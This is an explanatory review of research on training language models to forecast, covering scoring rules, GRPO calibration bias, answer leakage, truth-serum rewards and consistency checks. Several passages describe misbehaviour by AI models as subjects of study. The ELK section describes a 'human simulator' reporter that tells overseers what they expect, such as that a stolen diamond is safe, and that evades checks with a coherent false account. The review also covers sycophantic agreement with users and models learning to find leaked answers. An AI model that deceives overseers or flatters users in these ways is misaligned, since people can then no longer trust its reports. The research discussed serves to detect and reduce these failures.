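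Chandak and colleagues, academic researchers who released their data and models, trained their forecaster, OpenForecaster, mainly on questions without a fixed list of answers. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². If the model reports its true chance p of being right, it scores p² on average, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds only 0.01 compared with not guessing. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a bonus of 1 for each right answer raised the average score for the same guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so it gives the model no reason to overstate its confidence.

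OpenForecaster named the right answer more often than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, but less often than some other large models. It also improved on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, though a few larger models still did better.

Mantic scored its model using a version of the log score that gives 100 for perfect foresight and zero for answering 50% every time. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, which is like raising the probability it typically gave to what actually happened from about 65% to 69%. When the model worked without Mantic's research summaries and its tool for combining scenarios, training added only 3 points, and the model never reached the fully equipped model's starting score.

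However, the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025, so the model could have learned from later training questions how some of the stories in the test turned out. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by making sure every test forecast came after the last training outcome. Mantic's system did beat the Metaculus crowd in the fall 2025 Cup, but that version used ordinary models with no forecasting training. Both companies behind the post also have something to sell, since Mantic builds forecasting systems and Thinking Machines provides the service that trained the model.

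Afifi and colleagues, from the company Future Principle, report that their model scored better than every leading model they tested. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.002 on 265 questions, far too small to show that it forecasts better. Both models did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market prices scored 0.189 on the same questions.

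The test conditions may also have favoured the trained model. Each model had three searches, and a strict filter removed any page that might reveal the outcome. In one published run, two of Opus 4.5's three searches returned nothing, and the filter blocked the only page it tried to open. The trained model had been trained under those limits on about 2,100 questions. When Afifi and colleagues gave the models the market price, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market.

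### Why forecasts drift to 0% or 100%

One cause is that GRPO divides each group's results by their standard deviation, a step Levy later named as a weakness of the thesis. For the four forecasts of the bill, the standard deviation is 0.057 if the bill passes and 0.168 if it fails, so the division cuts the weight of a failure relative to a success by about two-thirds. The average training signal becomes −0.80 for the 60% forecast, −0.07 for 70%, +0.37 for 80% and +0.51 for 90%. Training now encourages 90% most, although it is 15 points too high, and discourages 70%, which is only 5 points too low.

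The imbalance grows as the forecasts rise. For a tight cluster of forecasts around f, the spread after a failure is f/(1 − f) times the spread after a success, which is three times at 75% and nine times at 90%. Dividing by the spread cancels out this difference, so forecasts move towards 100% for any event with a better than even chance and towards 0% for any other.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With the division, the trained model gave every category either 1% or 99%, and the average gap between its forecasts and how often the events happened was 24 percentage points. Without it, the gap was 0.2 points. They then trained a small Qwen model to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using results from real experiments. The gap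 was 29 points with the division and 4 without. In both versions, about two thirds of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the problem.

Bereket and Leskovec trained with the log score and calculated, but did not test, that the Brier score should produce a similar bias. The 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues supports that calculation. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of these extreme forecasts made with the division were exactly 0% or 100%. One was a 0% chance that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, although the chance was described as "almost zero" in the model's reasoning.

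Leaving out the division is now common, as in OpenForecaster, *Future-as-Label* and Mantic's model, but it can cause a different problem. Some of the 2025 model's answers began to switch between English and Chinese or turn into gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues deducted reward for nonsense, stray languages and missing explanations. Mantic found training steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because a single Brier penalty can't exceed 1. *Future-as-Label* used the log score but kept every forecast between 0.1% and 99.9%.

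### Leaks and lucky reasoning

Leaked answers inflate a model's test scores, and in training they can also make the model worse. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 questions without removing text that gave away the answers, its forecasts became less accurate, presumably because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Removing that text fixed the problem. Applying the other filters as well gave better results with only 10,000 questions.

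Models can't have already seen the answers to live questions, because the answers don't exist yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects 500 questions each evening about the following day. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters searched the web and made forecasts, and a day later the system looked up the outcomes and updated the models. All three generally improved over eight days. But they could read prediction market sites, so they may have partly learned to look up the market price.

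Training on outcomes can also reward bad reasoning. If a model misreads a committee vote, gives the bill a 90% chance of passing, and the bill passes, training reinforces the misreading along with the forecast. Xu et al. warn that rewarding a model for one realised outcome can teach it to write arguments that fit the outcome rather than the evidence available beforehand. A single outcome also provides little information about which of the model's many searches helped.

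One of the runs that Afifi and colleagues published shows how this could happen. The question, asked on June 11, 2026, was whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30. The trained model spent its first searches on Trump's first term and the 2024 election campaign, as if that election were still to come, and cut its estimate to 8%. After its last search turned up an article about current negotiations, it raised the estimate to 75%, then settled on 20%. Opus 4.5 found a report on indirect talks from that February and answered 35%. No meeting took place, so the trained model got the better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.12, despite its weaker research.

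In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs by leading AI systems on 30 live Polymarket questions. Runs with a clear reasoning error predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without one. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Sound reasoning should still produce more correct predictions over thousands of questions, but training on outcomes is clearly a slow way to teach it.

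Chandak and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for names instead of yes or no, since a model that reasons badly will guess a name correctly much less often than a yes or no answer. Chai and colleagues went further and removed outcomes from the reward. Instead, another model graded each stage of the research against a checklist, without access to the outcomes. Their trained model scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, where lower is better, well ahead of GPT-5.5's 0.205 but behind the market's 0.134. But the grader's standard for good reasoning also comes largely from human text, so it may give high grades to arguments that everyone finds convincing but are wrong.

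### Waiting for the answer

Han and colleagues discarded about 36% of the next-day questions in *FutureWorld* because the system could not retrieve an outcome a day later. Either a source had not updated or the event had been postponed.

Questions about the more distant future are much harder to train on. The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* covered days or weeks, and those of Afifi and colleagues covered 7 to 90 days. Old questions help little, because developers can train a model to forecast only events that happened after its training text ends. To train on five-year forecasts today, a developer would need a model whose training text ended at least five years ago. Chandak and colleagues point out that any fixed set of questions also loses value as newer models come out, since the answers may be in those models' training text. They released their method for writing new questions partly for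 that reason.

Outcome training gives the most feedback on short-range questions, where there are often good market prices already. Little is known about whether learning to forecast the next month also makes a model better at forecasting the next decade. OpenForecaster's answers to questions reaching as far as 2028 became more consistent with one another after training. A consistent forecaster, for example, never gives an event a higher chance of happening by June than by December of the same year. But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, such as when all the probabilities are too low.

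### Knowledge or better calibration

A better Brier score can come from telling likely events from unlikely ones or just from better calibration. Calibration is easy to improve, because anyone with a record of a model's past forecasts can fit a formula that pulls its forecasts towards 50%. Xu et al. recommend comparing outcome training with such a correction, using the same data and computing power, but none of the five experiments made this comparison.

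In *Future-as-Label*, the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened fell from about 22 percentage points to 10 on the Metaculus questions. The Brier score includes the square of that gap. If the gap was similar at every probability level, a rough estimate is that better calibration accounts for 0.036 of the 0.068 improvement in the score, or about half. The same calculation for the 2025 model gives only 0.004 of 0.025, although combining seven runs probably contributed to the rest. Afifi and colleagues say their largest and most reliable gains were in calibration and in how often the model gave an answer, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

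Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster on three sets of questions unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which resemble difficult exams. Its calibration improved on all three. News stories can't have taught it much exam science, so it had apparently learned something general about estimating how likely its answers are to be correct. That could make a model more useful outside forecasting, for instance by having it answer "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%.

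Calibration can't fully explain OpenForecaster's improvement, though, because the model also named the right answer more often after training, and changing a probability doesn't change which name it gives. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 25 percentage points in accuracy from the same data, but some of that may have come from learning to reason at length, which it hadn't been trained to do before. But training only on questions that ask for a name didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

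Mantic reports that its trained model makes different errors from other models, which makes it useful in a combination. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, giving the trained model 40% of the weight. Only Grok 4 was harder to replace. This suggests that training added some information the other models lacked, but it isn't conclusive. Mantic measured the difference between models by the distance between their probabilities, which can also be large when two models rank events identically but one is more confident. Mantic also appears to have chosen the weights that did best on the test questions themselves, so luck may have affected them.

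Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, tested more directly whether a simple correction would be enough. They first trained models on example investigations written by a model that knew the outcomes, then used reinforcement learning on actual share returns. A forecast scored zero if it got the direction of the move wrong, and otherwise up to 100, depending on how close it was to the size of the move. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 24.0 to 47.0, and about 85% of the gain came from changes in the size of its forecasts rather than their direction.

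The best single multiplier raised the untrained model's score only to 31.6, and a separate one for each time horizon raised it to 34.2. When Guo and colleagues gave the untrained model the evidence that the trained one had collected, its score rose from 23.1 to 31.2, while the trained model scored 44.6 with the same evidence. Training had therefore improved what the model looked up and, to a greater extent, how well it interpreted the evidence.

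Two features of the test make the gain look larger than it is. First, the score favours bold forecasts. If a share is equally likely to rise 4% or fall 3%, forecasting the true average of +0.5% scores about 11 points, while forecasting +4% scores 50. Second, Guo and colleagues selected tasks in which the earlier evidence pointed towards what later happened. On all 412 candidate tasks from the latest period, the smaller model scored 25.9, below the 28.3 of a simple rule based on recent price trends. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 35.2 and still beat that rule and the leading general models.

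## Training signals for questions that no outcome settles soon

Outcome rewards work only for questions that are settled soon enough to score. Suppose someone asks a model whether the world's population will be smaller in 2100 than today, and most people put the chance at 20% while the evidence supports 40%. If the model answers 20%, no outcome can correct it for more than 70 years. Some causal questions, such as whether a policy lowered inflation, are never settled by an outcome.

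A developer can still train the model on people's ratings of its answers, on comparisons between many answers to the same question, or on whether its forecasts are consistent with each other. To move the model beyond what people believe, each of these signals would have to push its forecast from the 20% that people believe towards 40%.

### Human ratings

Developers commonly train chat models by having people compare answers and then making the preferred kind of answer more likely. Raters can't check a forecast about 2100, so they have to judge it by how convincing it is. If they thought an event had a 20% chance and marked forecasts down for differing from that, a forecast that copied their opinion would score better than a forecast of 40%. A benchmark that scores forecasts against the crowd's rewards copying in the same way.

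Real raters also read the reasoning, which helps because recognising a good argument is often easier than coming up with one. A rater who has never thought about birth rates, for example, may see good data on them and move from 20% to 35%. Ratings can therefore train a model to go beyond what raters already believed. But a misleading argument can also persuade raters, and no outcome will soon expose it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites research showing that raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. The effect is strongest on subjective and political questions, where answers are also hardest for users to check.

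### Reporting what people would conclude, or what the model knows

A model could work out a better forecast than its raters and still tell them what they expect to hear. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences, and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. To predict that picture correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but a person who sees only the picture would say the diamond is safe.

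The developer adds a component, the reporter, which answers questions using those calculations. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. A "direct translator" puts the model's calculations into human terms and answers that the diamond is gone. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and answers that the diamond is safe.

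Suppose people supply the answers to 1,000 training questions and get 50 wrong. A direct translator that is always right will match 950 of their answers, while a human simulator will match all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the developer finds and removes the 50 mistakes, both score perfectly on the remaining 950. Training then favours neither, and the developer can't tell from the scores which one it has produced.

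Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would go on to answer hard ones honestly, because the model has already inferred what is happening. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they kept looking if they could find one plausible way for a method to fail. In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better methods. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but could still describe a way for each main type of proposal to fail. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a simulator could get that reward by varying its answers arbitrarily among those a person would find believable.

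Another approach looks for signs of truth in the model's internal calculations instead of using a reporter. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested this on 16 open models. The common methods didn't find a signal that worked reliably across settings, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

Forecasters face the same reporting problem. In the earlier example, a pretrained model might give "passed" a 75% probability when predicting a news report about the bill, but answer 60% when asked directly. Ratings from people who also believe 60% would not train it to change that answer. A direct translator would report the 75%. But it can only report the model's own estimates, so if the model's estimate for the population question is 20%, the translator will report 20%.

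### Answers that are more popular than expected

Sometimes a minority knows the answer and the majority outvotes it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find that minority without knowing the answer. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The rule then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer.

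Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania:

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 75% |
| No | 35% | 25% |

"Yes" wins the vote, but "no" is 10 points more popular than predicted, so the rule selects "no". That is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg.

To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, compared with 65% when it isn't. People who aren't sure will predict a figure between those two. Those who say "yes" lean towards the higher one and predict 78% on average, while those who say "no" predict 70%, so the overall average is about 75%. The predictions allow for both possibilities, but Philadelphia isn't the capital, so only 65% say "yes" and the wrong answer gets fewer votes than predicted.

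In the original experiments, the rule made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, according to MIT, where Prelec works.

The rule works only if people answer honestly and predict one another's answers without bias, and if some of them know the right answer. It fails if the people who know the answer don't realise that others don't. It can also fail when a false belief is more common than people think. If 10% of people say that the Moon landings were fake and the average prediction is 5%, the rule selects "fake" as the right answer.

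That is a serious weakness for forecasts about the distant future. Suppose 30% of people say that the population will be smaller in 2100, but on average people predicted that only 20% would say so. Some of the 30% may be demographers with good evidence, or they may all have read the same alarming book. The rule selects "smaller" either way. It also produces an answer, not a probability such as 40%.

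### Paying people to be honest

The rule grew out of the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004 as a way to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. Each person's score has two parts. One depends on the answer they gave:

ln(share who gave that answer ÷ average predicted share).

Prelec averages the predictions with a geometric mean. If that gives the same 75% "yes" and 25% "no" as before, each person who said "no" gets ln(0.35 ÷ 0.25), or +0.34, and each who said "yes" gets ln(0.65 ÷ 0.75), or −0.14. The other part of the score penalises inaccurate predictions of the group's answers, so someone who predicted 75% "yes" would lose about 0.02.

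People can't raise their expected score by giving the answer they think will be popular, because the predictions already allow for its popularity. They do better by giving the answer they believe. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, so they expect it to be more common than others predict. The proof that honest answers raise the expected score assumes that the group is large, that its members start from the same beliefs, and that everyone else answers honestly. It applies to any belief, so a person who believes a myth should report the myth.

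### Truth serums for language models

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, tried a related idea on TruthfulQA. Goel divided the probability a model assigns to an answer after the question by the probability it assigns to the same answer after only a question mark. If the question is which Dutch city is home to the government, Amsterdam has an advantage because people write about it more than they write about The Hague. The division removes some of that advantage.

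Choosing the listed answer with the highest ratio gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 an accuracy of 58%, compared with 34% when choosing the answer with the highest total probability. But total probability favours short answers, and adjusting for length alone gave 54%, only 4 points below the ratio. The ratio raised accuracy from 33% to 73% on questions about common misconceptions, but lowered it from 75% to 8% on those about misinformation, where the right answer was often "I have no comment". Goel noticed that giving even less weight to the question could appear to improve the results, which suggests that some of the gain came from the way TruthfulQA's true answers are written.

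Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion, and trained on 800 of them. For each question, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The training program scored the responses against one another as if they had come from 64 people, and never used the correct answers.

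After training with the truth serum, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4% on 100 test questions. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user gave an opinion and fell by 2 points when the user didn't. Training on the correct answers instead cut the share of changed answers to 5% and raised accuracy by 17 points when the user gave an opinion, so the truth serum did nearly as well without the correct answers.

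The result may not generalize, though. The researchers ran each experiment once, and three of the four other models hardly changed on the same questions. The fourth improved, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version to keep. They also can't fully explain why the method worked. Rewarding only the predictions about other people, regardless of the answer, still cut the share of changed answers by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full score.

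Even when the method works, it restores what the model believed before the user spoke. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if those beliefs were wrong, the reward would preserve the error. If all 64 responses answer that the population won't be smaller in 2100, and all predict unanimous agreement, each scores zero. Equal scores favor no response over another, so training never changes a belief that all the responses share.

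A different reward led to a similar result. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored each answer by how much it helped a separate model predict the answers of others. For example, an answer that raises the probability of another from 20% to 40% scores ln 2, or 0.69. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scoring model was about one-sixtieth its size. However, three of the four models supplying the answers were honest, and the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama that had not been trained to deceive. The reward recovered knowledge the model already had, but there is no sign that it added any. When several models repeat the same myth, one model's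 answer also helps predict the others', so this reward can't be relied on to remove the myth.

The surprisingly popular rule has the same difficulty with groups of models. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), five open models answered each question 25 times and predicted how other models would answer. On 100 yes-or-no questions about events after their training, single answers were right 49% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. The rule, applied to each model's answers, was right 48% to 52% of the time.

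The researchers consider this the clearest evidence against such methods, but the models were only guessing, so there was no informed minority to find. Their 100 factual questions are a better test because most of the models' answers were right. On these questions, the rule scored within about 2 points of a simple majority vote for every model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

Models also make poor crowds because they are so alike. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them random strings of characters and had them choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but the choices of some pairs of models still correlated at up to 0.35.

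Known answers can help identify mistakes that models share. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) trained a program on examples with known answers to predict when most of a group of simpler classifiers would be wrong. They report better results than majority voting. A developer could use settled forecasts to learn when crowds tend to be wrong and apply those lessons to questions about 2100, but nobody could check for decades whether the lessons still held.

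### Consistency checks

Some mistakes are visible before the outcome is known. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1. If a model gives a 20% chance that the population will be smaller in 2100 and, when asked separately, a 90% chance that it won't, at least one of those forecasts is wrong. Someone who bought a contract on each at those prices, with the correct one paying $1, would spend $1.10 and get back $1 whatever happened.

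Paleka and colleagues have proposed checks of this kind for AI forecasters. Other checks compare the probabilities a forecaster gives for the same event happening by different dates, or for combinations of events. For example, the probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Testers can score violations without waiting for the outcomes, and developers can train models to avoid them.

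A developer can always correct a violation in a way that improves the Brier score. If the two forecasts add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each lowers their total penalty by d²/2, whether or not the event happens. Here d is 0.10, so the forecasts become 15% and 85%. The developer can be sure that this lowers the total penalty by 0.005, even though the question won't resolve until 2100.

The gain is small, however, because the forecasts are still far from 40% and 60%. The original pair's errors add 0.2² + 0.3², or 0.130, to the expected penalty, and the corrected pair's add 0.125. The forecast of a smaller population has also moved in the wrong direction, from 20% to 15%. A consistent forecaster who says 20% and 80% does better than either pair, adding 0.080, but is still off by 20 percentage points on both forecasts. A forecaster can also pass this check perfectly without knowing anything,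 by answering 50% to every question and its opposite.

More demanding checks rule out answering 50% to every question, but they can't rule out a coherent set of false beliefs. The Alignment Research Center describes how a human simulator could pass them by choosing one complete account of the world that a person would find believable and answering every question to fit it.

Consistency could be more useful in combination with outcomes. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that birth rates will fall further by 2030. It gives a 30% chance of a smaller population in 2100 if they do and 10% if they don't. Its overall forecast should then be

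0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%.

If training on similar short-range questions teaches the model that the chance of a further fall is 90%, the same calculation gives 28%. An outcome from the next few years has then moved the forecast for 2100 towards the 40% that the evidence supports. To reach 40%, the model would also have to raise the 30% to about 43%, and no outcome before 2100 will directly show that it should.

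The model could also restore consistency by keeping its long-range forecast at 20% and lowering the 30% conditional forecast to about 21%. Either change would pass the consistency check. A developer who wants the new evidence to affect the long-range forecast therefore has to hold the two conditional forecasts fixed, and needs a good reason to trust them.
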